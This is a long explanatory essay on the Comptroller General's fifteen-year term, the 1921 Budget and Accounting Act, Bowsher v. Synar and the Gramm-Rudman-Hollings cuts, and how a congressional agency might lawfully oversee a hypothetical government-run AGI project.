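# The Comptroller General's Tenure, Bowsher v. Synar and What an Agency of Congress Could Do over a State-Run AGI Project

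## Executive power, removal and the agencies that work for Congress

The Comptroller General of the United States heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO staff examine how departments spend public money, write legal analyses and look into programmes that congressional committees ask about. They also decide disputes over the award of government contracts, according to the agency's account of the office, *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. The President appoints the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, to a single fifteen-year term, but only Congress can start a removal.

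The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), so it cannot give the GAO the power to execute the law. The same limit would apply to a new body under Congress that oversaw a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. How strict the limit is depends on what counts as executing a law.

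### Making a law, executing it and checking the result

Suppose Congress passes a statute against deceptive sales calls. The statute caps the fines and lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, write the detailed rules. At that point Congress has made a law, but nobody has executed it yet.

The FTC then has to decide whether a recorded call presented as coming from "your bank" is deceptive, which of several thousand complaints deserve an investigator, whether to sue a firm, and how large a penalty to seek. All of this is execution of the law, and the FTC does a great deal of it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), cited the more than 80 statutes the agency is responsible for and civil penalties in the billions of dollars.

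An auditor examines how many complaints the FTC opened, how long the cases took, and whether the agency spent its money on what Congress appropriated it for. The auditor's report may embarrass the commissioners, but nobody has to obey it, and it doesn't change any firm's obligations. Congress can respond by amending the statute or cutting the budget, but it doesn't have to act.

Courts define execution more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Bowsher* described interpreting a statute in order to put it into effect as "the very essence of 'execution' of the law", and it took the same view of judgement about the facts on which the statute's application depends. Someone who only does arithmetic can therefore be executing a law, if the law requires other people to act on the result. Suppose a law says that any firm loses its licence to telephone customers once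 an auditor certifies that it has drawn 500 justified complaints. The auditor only counts and reports, but the count determines whether the firm keeps its licence.

There are plain cases on either side of that one. In *Slaughter* the majority treated issuing binding rules, adjudicating in-house and suing in the name of the United States as clearly executive, but declined to say where executive power ends. Arguments about new kinds of oversight body therefore have to compare them with old ones.

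Once Congress has passed a statute, it can control how the statute is executed only by passing another one. In 1983 the Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress reverse the Attorney General's decision on whether to deport someone. The *Bowsher* majority relied on that ruling, reasoning that if an officer controlled by Congress executed the laws, Congress would in effect have the same veto.

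### Why the power to dismiss amounts to control

Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power, which is the power to carry out the law. No President can do that alone, so Presidents rely on officers of the United States, who hold continuing federal offices with significant authority. The President usually nominates these officers and the Senate confirms them. For lesser posts, whose holders the Constitution calls "inferior officers," Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department make appointments without the Senate.

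An officer is appointed once but can face dismissal for as long as she holds the job. The judges who first heard the *Bowsher* case wrote that an officer must fear, and obey, "only the authority that can remove him". They called this a "here-and-now subservience", which exists even if nobody ever uses the power. An FTC commissioner considering whether to investigate a firm that the President favours knows, without being told, that she might lose her job over it. She would have less to worry about if the President had to prove misconduct before dismissing her. If Congress alone could dismiss her, she would worry instead about displeasing the committee chairs.

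This inference about incentives has weak spots. Officials also care about their reputation and their profession, and someone limited to a single term has less reason to please anybody. Dissenters in *Bowsher* made a related objection, that Congress was unlikely to use its removal power. The majority's view, which is the law, was that the separation of powers cannot depend on whether an officer is on good terms with Congress.

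For most of the twentieth century Congress tried to loosen the President's hold on some regulators with for-cause protection, a rule that an officer may be dismissed only for listed reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The President could still remove an FTC commissioner, but not over a policy disagreement. In June 2026 *Slaughter* ended that protection at the FTC. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It also recounts that President Trump had already dismissed dozens of protected officials since January 2025. A separate ruling on the same day kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, on the ground that the central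 bank has a distinct history.

### Where a federal body can sit

The Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the President and the courts, and a public body ordinarily belongs with one of them. The departments and, after *Slaughter*, probably almost every regulator that can bind private parties belong under the President. The courts are very independent because their judges can be removed only through impeachment, but they decide only the disputes brought to them and do not send out inspectors or search for problems. A few bodies do not fit neatly into one branch. The Tax Court, for example, is called a court and works like one but is outside the judicial branch, and the justices left open whether its members can be protected from removal.

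Congress has its own agencies as well. The *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, so long as it does not force them on the President. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* (2024), counted ten legislative-branch agencies and similar entities. The main ones are these:

| Agency | What it does | Who chooses its head |
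|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Audits and investigates federal programmes and spending | The President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission recommends names; 15 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | Estimates spending, revenue and deficits | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore; 4 years |
| Library of Congress | Keeps the national collection and serves Congress with research | The President, with Senate consent; 10 years |
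| Congressional Research Service | Writes research and briefings for members and committees, inside the Library | The Librarian of Congress; no fixed term |
| Government Publishing Office | Publishes official federal documents | The President, with Senate consent; 10 years |
| Architect of the Capitol | Maintains the Capitol's buildings and grounds | A commission of 12 members of Congress; 10 years |
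| Capitol Police | Guards the Capitol and the people who work there | The Capitol Police Board; no fixed term |

The remaining three are small. One is an office for the workplace rights of congressional employees, one runs exchanges for foreign leaders, and the third, the Stennis Center, trains congressional staff. The GAO, the Budget Office and the Research Service matter most for inspections. The Congressional Research Service (2011) groups them as the agencies that support Congress with research and analysis, but only the GAO specialises in auditing.

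Being on this list does not settle who controls an agency. The President chooses three of the heads, and the rules on dismissal vary by office. Either house can remove the director of the Congressional Budget Office by its own vote. The chief of the Capitol Police serves at the pleasure of a board. The Comptroller General can be removed by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice and a chance to be heard, and the only permitted grounds are permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. For the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Government Publishing Office, the Research Service's survey lists a term of years but no removal rule, a gap that became important at the Library in 2025.

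The Architect of the Capitol is an example of what can follow from such a gap. Until 2023 the President appointed the Architect from candidates recommended by a congressional commission. In October 2022 the office's inspector general reported that the Architect, J. Brett Blanton, had abused his authority and misused government property. A House committee questioned him in February 2023, and four days later the White House told him that his appointment was over. The President's staff had dismissed the head of an agency of Congress. Many people in Congress are unlikely to have regretted his departure, but that December Congress took the power of appointment away from the President. Twelve members of Congress now choose the Architect by majority vote and can remove the Architect the same way.

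### Resolutions and vetoes

Removal by "joint resolution" differs from removal by simple or concurrent resolution. A simple resolution passes only one house, and either house can use one to remove the director of the Congressional Budget Office. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the President or make law. Congress uses it for its own business, such as setting the outline of the annual budget. A joint resolution passes both houses and goes to the President to sign or veto, as a bill does, and once in force it binds like any statute.

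In the sales-call example, if both houses adopted a concurrent resolution directing the FTC to drop the case, the commissioners could continue it anyway. A joint resolution to the same effect would end the case if the President signed it. If he vetoed it, each house would need a two-thirds vote to override him. With every seat filled and every member voting, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 senators could sustain the veto.

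The same vote thresholds apply to removing a Comptroller General. Congress needs a simple majority in each house if the President agrees and two-thirds of each house if he does not. The President can therefore help protect a Comptroller General but cannot dismiss one. In *Bowsher*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the veto little weight. Because Congress could override it, the Court read the statute as letting Congress remove the Comptroller General by itself.

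### A state-run AGI project and its inspectors

If the federal government owned or directed a programme to build AGI, officials whom the President can dismiss would run it. He could probably also dismiss any inspectors in the executive branch, including whoever had to report that a model was unsafe or that someone in the White House was using it illegally. Before June 2026, Congress might have set up a commission whose members could be removed only for cause and hoped that the courts would uphold it. After *Slaughter*, that seems unlikely to succeed, at least for a commission with power to bind anyone. The remaining way to protect inspectors from dismissal by the President is to place them under Congress, where the Comptroller General already is.

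In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. Either proposal would leave the President in charge of the technology unless Congress arranged otherwise.

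No state-run AGI project was publicly known in late 2026. Private firms build the leading systems, and the government consults them, buys from them and, to a modest degree, supervises them. The Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The President described its job as reaching out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that when the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, the Attorney General said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

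The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, comes closest to a public project, but the companies supply the computing power. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) put their pledges at $2.4 billion. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* draws a contrast with the 1940s, when the government started the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. A classified programme could exist without appearing in any of these sources.

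Nationalisation would take a political decision that nobody in power has announced. Congress would have to design the oversight at the same time, because a President who already controlled the project would have little reason to sign a law that put inspectors into it. Congress would then need to know which tasks, such as auditing the accounts, testing the models or ordering a halt, it could lawfully give to its own agency and which it would have to leave to people the President can dismiss. It would also need to know how well its agency could do the tasks it was allowed to take on.

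## How the Comptroller General got a fifteen-year term, 1789–1980

In 1921 Congress first protected the government's chief auditor from dismissal by the President. Before then the job belonged to the Comptroller of the Treasury, whom the President could dismiss. Congress first debated that official's tenure in 1789, and judges who disagree about the President's removal power still quote that debate.

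### Madison and the Comptroller of the Treasury

*An Act to establish the Treasury Department* (1789) gave the new department a Secretary, a Comptroller, an Auditor, a Treasurer, a Register and an assistant to the Secretary. A merchant who had sold flour to the army, for example, would send his bill and receipts to the Auditor, who examined them, certified the balance and passed the papers to the Comptroller for a decision. If the merchant thought the Auditor's figure too low, he had six months to appeal to the Comptroller. The Comptroller also countersigned the Secretary's warrants, which were orders to pay money out, and directed prosecutions of revenue officers who had not handed over what they had collected. Some of this work resembled a judge's, but directing prosecutions was plainly executive.

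The House had already spent days that summer arguing about whether the President could dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs. The Constitution mentions no way of removing an executive officer except impeachment. Some members thought impeachment was the only way, others thought the Senate had to consent, and a third group thought Congress could set whatever terms it liked. James Madison of Virginia wavered, then sided with those who thought the Constitution itself gave the President the power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026), the House first wrote the President's power into the bill creating the department, by 33 or 34 votes to 20. Days later it replaced those words with a vaguer clause about who would keep the department's papers if the Secretary were removed. The Senate split 10–10, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie in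 favour of the bill. The Supreme Court reads the episode as a decision for the President, but many historians doubt that a majority ever agreed on the reason.

When the Treasury bill came up, Madison suggested that the Comptroller might need a different rule. He told the House that the office was "not purely of an Executive nature", because its main business was to decide whether citizens' claims on the government were lawful and just. He proposed that the Comptroller serve for a fixed number of years "unless sooner removed by the President" and be eligible for reappointment. Under this plan, the President could have dismissed the Comptroller, the Senate would have had to approve him again for each new term, and the House could have impeached him. Madison saw that claimants might distrust an officer so dependent on the government, so he wanted to let them petition the Supreme Court.

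William Smith of South Carolina said the Comptroller ought to be independent of the President. Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts at first thought Madison was proposing something like a judge's tenure. When Madison corrected him, Sedgwick objected that the plan would make the Comptroller more subordinate than any other officer. Madison seems to have withdrawn the plan, and Congress passed the Act without it.

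In 2026 the justices in *Slaughter* disagreed about what Madison had meant. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, quoted his remark that there "may be strong reasons" for not letting an officer like the Comptroller serve at the pleasure of the executive branch. Chief Justice Roberts replied in a footnote to the Court's opinion that Madison never suggested forbidding the President to remove the Comptroller, and that his actual proposal left the President free to do so.

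Roberts is right about the proposal, since the words "unless sooner removed by the President" are very hard to read as a protection. It is less clear why Madison thought he needed them. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that the President could not dismiss at will an officer to whom the law gave a five-year term. If members of the First Congress assumed the same, a fixed term alone would have protected the Comptroller, and Madison added the words to prevent that. He would then have been treating removal as a matter for Congress to settle, which is closer to Sotomayor's view. But he may simply have wanted to avoid doubt. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts no longer seem to read a bare term of years as Marshall did. Scholars who favour a strong presidential removal power have struggled with the passage too. *Madison, the Comptroller of the Treasury,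 and the Unitary Executive* (2026), on the legal blog Point of Order, reports that one of them, Saikrishna Prakash, has variously suggested that people misread Madison, that Madison was confused and that he was wrong.

Point of Order focuses more on the apparently undisputed principle that the President should not decide the claims himself. William Howard Taft wrote in 1916, after his presidency and before he became Chief Justice, that a President could dismiss a Comptroller he disliked and appoint another with the Senate's consent, but could not "control or revise" the Comptroller's decisions on whether a payment was lawful. A President who wanted a different ruling therefore had to replace the Comptroller with someone the Senate would confirm. This gave the rulings some protection but did little to protect the Comptroller's job.

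### Wilson's veto and the Act of 1921

By the 1910s both parties wanted to change how the government planned its spending. *Public Laws* begins its account of budget legislation with a commission on economy and efficiency that sat under Taft from 1910 to 1912, and notes that Republicans campaigned on budget reform in 1916 and 1920 and Democrats in 1920. In 1920 Congress passed a bill that combined a national budget system with an independent audit of the accounts under a new officer, the Comptroller General.

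Under the bill, the President would have appointed the Comptroller General and an assistant with the Senate's consent, but only Congress could have removed them, either by impeachment or by a concurrent resolution, which is not sent to the President. Congress would have had to give notice, hold a hearing and rely on one of the causes the bill listed.

President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the budget bill on 4 June 1920. He considered it unconstitutional because it took away the President's power to remove officers he had appointed, according to the newspaper report *Veto Falls on Budget Bill*. He said he was "in entire sympathy with its objects" and was returning it as early as he could so that Congress might fix the defect before adjourning. Wilson was already in a similar dispute over Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom he had dismissed without the Senate consent required by an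 1876 statute. In 1926 the Supreme Court, with Taft now presiding, held that statute invalid in *Myers v. United States*.

The House tried to override the budget veto the same day. The vote was 178 to 103, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, which was ten short of the 188 needed for a two-thirds majority. According to the newspaper report *House Changes Bill to Suit President*, Republican leaders agreed on 5 June to give the President control over the two officers, and the House passed the amended bill and sent it to the Senate. That version never became law.

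After Wilson left office in March 1921, a House committee promptly withdrew the concession and restored removal by impeachment or concurrent resolution. In its report to the U.S. House of Representatives (1921), the committee called this one of the features vital to a successful budget system. The Senate took up and passed its own bill on 26 April (*Congressional Record*, 1921). The final text, *An Act To provide a national budget system and an independent audit* (1921), usually called the Budget and Accounting Act, became law on 10 June. It replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can sign or veto.

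This met Wilson's objection only in part. The President still could not dismiss a Comptroller General himself, so Wilson's full argument would have required a veto of the 1921 Act as well. When the Supreme Court considered the clause in 1986, it objected to the removal power that Congress had kept.

Congress also abolished the office of Comptroller of the Treasury and transferred its powers and the work of the Treasury's auditors to the new General Accounting Office, which it renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004. Like the old Comptroller, the Comptroller General decided whether payments were lawful, but did not work inside an executive department.

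The Act gave the Comptroller General a single fifteen-year term. Madison would have used a renewable term to keep his Comptroller obedient, since the officer would have needed the President and the Senate to reappoint him. Under the Act, neither could influence the Comptroller General by offering or withholding another term.

### The statute today

The current rules are in section 703 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, which keeps the main design of 1921, including the single fifteen-year term.

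Congress can remove a Comptroller General by joint resolution for a broad range of causes. Inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance concern the job itself. A felony or conduct involving "moral turpitude" (an old legal phrase for seriously dishonest or immoral behaviour) covers what the officer does outside the job, and permanent disability covers an officer who has done nothing wrong but can no longer work. Congress cannot lawfully remove a Comptroller General merely for publishing an unwelcome report, but it might call a run of unwelcome reports inefficient. Congress has used wording similar to "inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance" in statutes since at least 1887, yet the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the Supreme Court had never settled precisely what those three terms mean.

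The statute requires notice and a hearing, so the officer can answer the charges. When a President dismisses a commissioner claiming cause, the commissioner can argue in court that there was none. No case has tested whether a Comptroller General could make the same argument against Congress. Impeachment does not depend on the statute's list, because the Constitution sets its own grounds, which are treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanours.

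The law also ties the Comptroller General's salary to the federal pay level that applies to many deputy secretaries, and in 1953 Congress set up a separate retirement system for the office, according to the Congressional Research Service. A pension presumably makes it easier for a Comptroller General near the end of the term to offend possible employers, though it doesn't stop anyone from wanting another job.

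The Comptroller General, rather than the President, must designate a GAO officer or employee to act if the post falls vacant. That person has all the powers of the office until the Senate confirms a successor. A President who could install a friendly acting head would have little need for the power to remove the Comptroller General. When David Walker resigned on 13 March 2008, Gene Dodaro, the GAO's chief operating officer, took over. The White House announced Dodaro's nomination only on 22 September 2010, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 22 December, after he had run the agency as acting head for two years and nine months.

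An acting head, however, is in a weaker position than a confirmed one, with no fifteen-year term and no right to stay once the Senate confirms someone else. An acting head who wants the permanent job needs the goodwill of the President, who nominates, and of the senators, who vote on the nomination. Orice Williams Brown, whom Dodaro had designated, became acting head when his term ended in December 2025.

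### The commission that suggests names

Until 1980 the President could choose a nominee without any formal advice from the House, which has no part in confirmations. In the GAO Act of that year Congress added a commission of ten of its own members, which has to form whenever the office falls vacant. The GAO lists them:

- the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate
- the majority and minority leaders of both houses
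- the chairs and the senior minority members of the two committees that oversee the GAO, which are now Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in the Senate and Oversight and Government Reform in the House

The majority party in each house gets three of the commission's ten seats, and the minority party gets two. A party that controls both houses has six seats and could outvote the other. If control is split, each party has five.

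The commission must recommend at least three people to the President, who may ask for more names. He typically picks someone from the list, according to the GAO, but the Constitution leaves the nomination to him. In 2023 Congress removed the President from the appointment of the Architect of the Capitol. The Congressional Research Service notes that doing the same for the Comptroller General may depend on what kind of officer he is under the Constitution's rules for appointing officers of the United States, and that Congress might have to take some powers away from an official it appointed itself.

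The commission process led to the confirmation of Charles Bowsher in 1981, Walker in 1998 and Dodaro in 2010. The process evidently cannot force a President to act quickly, since Dodaro's confirmation took so long. A President can ask for more names or not nominate anyone, and the Senate can leave a nomination waiting. Under the Act, the vacancy that opened at the end of 2025 called for a fourth commission.

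### Counting the votes for removal

The switch from a concurrent to a joint resolution matters most when the President disagrees with Congress. These are the votes each route requires, with every seat filled and every member voting:

| Route | House | Senate | President's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, as in the 1920 bill | 218 | 51 | None |
| Joint resolution with the President's signature | 218 | 51 | Signs |
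| Joint resolution over a veto | 290 | 67 | Vetoes |
| Impeachment and conviction | 218 | 67 | None |

Fifty senators and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote could also pass a joint resolution. In practice, a resolution usually needs the support of more than 51 senators, because senators can keep debating it until 60 of them vote to stop. A party with a narrow majority therefore could not dismiss a Comptroller General without help from the other party, unless it changed the Senate's rules.

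Absences lower all of these numbers. When the House voted on Wilson's veto in 1920, 281 members took part. The 178 who voted to override would have been far more than the 141 needed to pass a concurrent resolution dismissing a Comptroller General, but too few to pass a joint resolution over a veto.

If the President were protecting a Comptroller General, Congress would need fewer votes to remove the officer by impeachment than to override a veto of a joint resolution of removal. Both take two-thirds of the Senate, but impeachment takes only a majority of the House, which is 72 fewer votes when everyone attends. The House would have to accuse the officer of a high crime or misdemeanour, though, and the Senate would have to hold a trial. Slowness or poor management would be a weak charge, and a disabled officer would have committed no offence. Members who could complain only of inefficiency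 would probably need the joint resolution, and so either the President's signature or the votes to override his veto, including 290 in the House.

Congress appears never to have removed a Comptroller General by either route. Dodaro was the eighth person to hold the office since 1921, and neither the GAO's history of the appointments nor the Congressional Research Service's survey mentions a dismissal. Walker resigned in 2008, after less than ten years. Perhaps the number of votes required deters Congress, or perhaps Congress has usually been content with its auditor. Without a known case, nobody knows how strictly Congress would read its own list of causes for removal.

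### What fifteen years protect against

The long term mainly protects the Comptroller General from the election cycle. The Constitution limits a President to ten years in office at most, and normally to eight, so a Comptroller General who completes the term outlasts the President who made the appointment. Dodaro served under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and then Trump again. The term also spans seven and a half Congresses, so committee chairs who dislike one year's reports may be in the minority when the next ones come out. An official with a four-year term would have to think about the next appointment almost from the start.

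The fifteen-year term also limits how often a President gets to choose a Comptroller General. If every Comptroller General served in full and the Senate filled each vacancy at once, a term would run out during roughly half of all eight-year presidencies. But a President who does get to choose is choosing for fifteen years. If he appoints a loyal ally and the Senate agrees, section 703 will protect that ally from later Presidents and from any later Congress that lacks the votes or the cause to remove him. Madison's renewable term would at least have given the Senate a chance to reconsider the appointee.

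A fixed term does not protect the agency's budget. Congress appropriates the GAO's money every year and can punish the office without removing the person who runs it. It can also change the office by ordinary statute, which needs the same majorities and presidential signature as removal by joint resolution but no hearing or proof of neglect. In 1921 Congress abolished the post of Comptroller of the Treasury, so it did not have to dismiss the man who held it. The Comptroller General's tenure also does not ensure that departments hand over their records or follow recommendations. Compliance depends on the GAO's powers, which Congress tried to enlarge in 1985 by giving the Comptroller General a say in how much the government had to cut from its spending.

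## The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act and Bowsher v. Synar, 1985–1986

In December 1985 Congress passed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, which aimed to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. The Act, better known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors, provided for automatic spending cuts in any year when the deficit stayed too high. The Comptroller General made the final decision on the size of the cuts. The House approved the Act by 271 votes to 154 and the Senate by 61 to 31. President Ronald Reagan signed it on 12 December but wrote in his signing statement that the Comptroller General's role made it constitutionally defective, and the Supreme Court agreed seven months later.

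### How the automatic cuts worked

The Act set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, which in the federal government runs from October to September. The maximum started at $171.9 billion for 1986 and fell to $144 billion, $108 billion, $72 billion, $36 billion and, for 1991, zero. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the yearly procedure, which went like this:

1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, each estimated the coming deficit.
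2. If the deficit was over the maximum by more than a set margin, each office worked out, programme by programme, the cuts that would bring it down to the maximum. Half had to come from defence and half from other spending, and some priority programmes were exempt.
3. The directors of the two offices sent a joint report to the Comptroller General.
4. The Comptroller General reviewed their report and wrote his own, with his own estimates and his own list of cuts. He had to give "due regard" to the directors' figures and explain where he departed from them.
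5. The President had to issue a sequestration order, imposing the cuts in the Comptroller General's report. He could not change or recalculate any of the figures.
6. Congress had a limited time to save the money in some other way. If it did not, the order took effect.

The size of the cuts depended heavily on the Comptroller General's deficit forecast. For fiscal 1987 the maximum deficit was $144 billion and the margin was $10 billion, so a forecast of $153 billion required no cuts, while one of $155 billion required cuts of $11 billion. A slightly lower forecast of economic growth could make that difference, and the Act barred the courts from reviewing the economic data, assumptions and methods behind his figures. The Act left him little discretion on most other points. It specified how to treat expiring taxes, federal pay and programmes that Congress had not yet funded, and set out in great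 detail how to divide the cuts.

House members wanted the Comptroller General involved because they suspected OMB of favouring the President. Leaving the job to CBO would have given it to a director chosen by congressional leaders. Representative Richard Gephardt said the arrangement walled off the decisions from both the President and Congress.

Officials first used the procedure within weeks, for a fiscal year that was already under way. The Act suspended the cost-of-living increases due to retired federal employees on 1 January 1986, and Reagan issued the sequestration order on 1 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Synar v. United States* (1986), the order would permanently cancel that year's increases when it took effect on 1 March. The Associated Press' *Judges Strike Down Key Part of Gramm-Rudman* (1986) put the first round of cuts at $11.7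 billion, with a deeper round to follow. The Act required half of the first round, about $5.85 billion, to come from defence and the other half from everything else.

### Myers, Buckley and Chadha

The Act's opponents could rely on three Supreme Court rulings about Congress's role in executing the law, but none applied exactly to the Comptroller General.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed Portland postmaster, Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress could not "draw to itself" the power to remove an executive officer, or even a right to take part in the removal. He accepted that when Congress lets a department head appoint minor officials, it may also restrict how the department head dismisses them. The Court narrowed *Myers* in 1935 to protect an FTC commissioner, but it kept the ban on Congress taking part in removals.

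*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) dealt with appointment. Congress had created the Federal Election Commission to police campaign finance, and its own leaders chose four of the six voting members. The Court held that people chosen this way were not officers of the United States and could not exercise significant authority under federal law. They could still gather information and investigate, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. But they could not enforce the law, for example by choosing to sue someone who had broken it. The Court reasoned that a lawsuit is the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law, so deciding to bring one goes beyond helping Congress to legislate. It let the commission's past acts stand and postponed its judgement for 30 days so that the President could appoint new commissioners.

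The third case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. Immigration law allowed the Attorney General to let him stay, and he did, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision under a clause known as a legislative veto. The Court held that the House's vote was lawmaking because it changed Chadha's legal rights, so it required the agreement of both houses and a chance for the President to sign or veto it.

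The Act's defenders therefore had an answer to each case. *Myers* involved a President who wanted to dismiss an officer and a Senate that claimed a say, whereas no President had tried to dismiss Bowsher. The problem in *Buckley* was that Congress had chosen the officers, but the President appoints the Comptroller General. In *Chadha*, the House had acted without the Senate or the President, while a joint resolution removing a Comptroller General has to go to both. The courts had to decide whether a broader principle lay behind the three rulings.

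### The suit and the first ruling

Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing, and eleven other members later joined him. The Act allowed members of Congress to sue before a panel of three judges, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department (1985) argued that the members had no standing, meaning that they had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The National Treasury Employees Union filed a nearly identical case on 31 December. The union's retired members had lost their cost-of-living increases, which clearly gave at least one plaintiff standing, so the Supreme Court never had to decide whether the members of Congress had it.

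The Justice Department normally defends federal statutes, but here it defended most of the Act while attacking the Comptroller General's role, as Bradfield, Ireland and Morgenthaler noted in a memo for the Federal Reserve. The executive branch was asking the judges to strike down the central mechanism of a law that the President had just signed. The GAO, the Senate and a bipartisan group of House leaders joined the case to defend the whole Act.

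The three-judge panel ruled on 7 February 1986. One of its members was Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court later that year. The members of Congress and the union had argued mainly that Congress had given away its power to make law by letting officials decide how much the government spent. The panel rejected this argument because the Supreme Court had let a wartime official fix prices across the economy in 1944, and the Comptroller General had much less discretion, since he only had to establish and predict facts.

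The panel then held that the same narrow discretion was executive. The Comptroller General had to judge the present and future facts that triggered the law and interpret unclear provisions on which items to cut, and his conclusions bound the President. The panel's two holdings are consistent, because deciding whether a statute's conditions have been met is a routine part of carrying it out and doesn't involve setting policy.

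Bowsher's lawyers replied that most of his duties were not executive, so the courts should judge his office as a whole and leave his tenure alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered that this theory would let Congress take over the power to remove any executive official, including the director of OMB. Nearly all of them do some work that resembles legislating or judging, and Congress could add a few such duties for the rest. The court therefore looked at each function separately. It held only that the Comptroller General could not determine the budget cuts, and assumed for the purposes of the case that everything else he did was assistance to Congress.

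The Act required the judges to suspend their order during an appeal. Bowsher's side gave notice of appeal within hours, according to the Associated Press, and the first round of cuts went ahead on 1 March.

### Whether Congress controlled the Comptroller General

The Supreme Court ruled on 7 July 1986, by seven votes to two, that the Comptroller General could not decide the cuts. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for himself and Justices Brennan, Powell, Rehnquist and O'Connor. Burger reasoned that the Comptroller General is subservient to Congress, because Congress can remove him, and so may not hold executive power, which deciding the cuts requires him to exercise.

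For the first step, Burger relied on the three-judge panel's principle that officers obey whoever can dismiss them. He added an argument from the text of the Constitution, which lets Congress remove officers through impeachment, but only for grave offences. The delegates in 1787 considered allowing impeachment for "maladministration" as well, but dropped the idea after Madison warned that so vague a word would let the Senate keep or dismiss officers as it pleased. Burger thought that "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty", two of the causes for removal listed in the 1921 Act, were loose enough for Congress to punish a Comptroller General who had merely displeased it.

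Burger also quoted members of Congress who had supported the 1921 Act, one of whom said that removal would give Congress "absolute control of the man's destiny in office". But Justice Byron White, dissenting, pointed out that all these speakers were discussing bills under which Congress could have removed the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, without the President. The speeches were out of date once Congress gave the President a part in the process. Burger's later evidence is stronger. Laws of 1945 and 1949 described the GAO as part of the legislative branch, and Comptroller General Lindsay Warren, a former congressman, testified in 1945 that he was "an agent of the Congress". This evidence places the GAO with Congress, but it doesn't necessarily show that Congress could make the Comptroller General change a figure, since many people describe themselves as somebody's agent without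 taking orders on every calculation.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but rejected this part of the argument. The list of causes for dismissing a Comptroller General closely resembled the one that then applied to an FTC commissioner, which everyone took as proof of the commissioner's independence from the President. Stevens thought it odd to treat similar words as proof that the Comptroller General was subservient to Congress. He preferred to presume that Congress would obey its own statute and remove an officer only for a cause that existed.

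The three-judge panel had anticipated this objection. It reasoned that the President's power to remove officials comes from his constitutional power to appoint them, and that Congress has no comparable source. The panel added that Congress can respond to a dismissal it opposes by cutting budgets, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a successor. If Congress dismissed an official against the President's wishes, he could do little except leave the office empty, which would harm his own administration. This second reason is rather weak for the Comptroller General, because the President can also veto the dismissal.

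The justices also disagreed about whether courts could review Congress's removal of an officer. White assumed that judges would check that Congress had held a hearing and had a real cause. Burger noted that the Act's defenders had been unwilling to say that they would. Without judicial review, the list of causes would restrain Congress only as far as Congress chose.

Burger's first step is weak as an account of how Comptrollers General behave. White noted that Congress had never threatened to remove any of the six who had served since 1921. He quoted a 1939 study by Harvey Mansfield, who favoured more presidential control over the office but still thought its political independence one of its outstanding features. The first step is stronger as a rule for designing institutions. Judges can't easily measure how intimidated an official feels, and under a test based on actual intimidation, a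 law that was valid under a friendly Congress would become invalid when relations soured. Burger compared the Comptroller General with a federal judge, writing that nobody would think judges more independent if Congress could remove them for inefficiency by joint resolution.

### White's case that the removal power was harmless

Despite the tone of his dissent, White agreed with the majority that Congress may not execute the law through its own agents and that fixing the cuts could be called executive. But he denied that the removal clause made the Comptroller General an agent of Congress.

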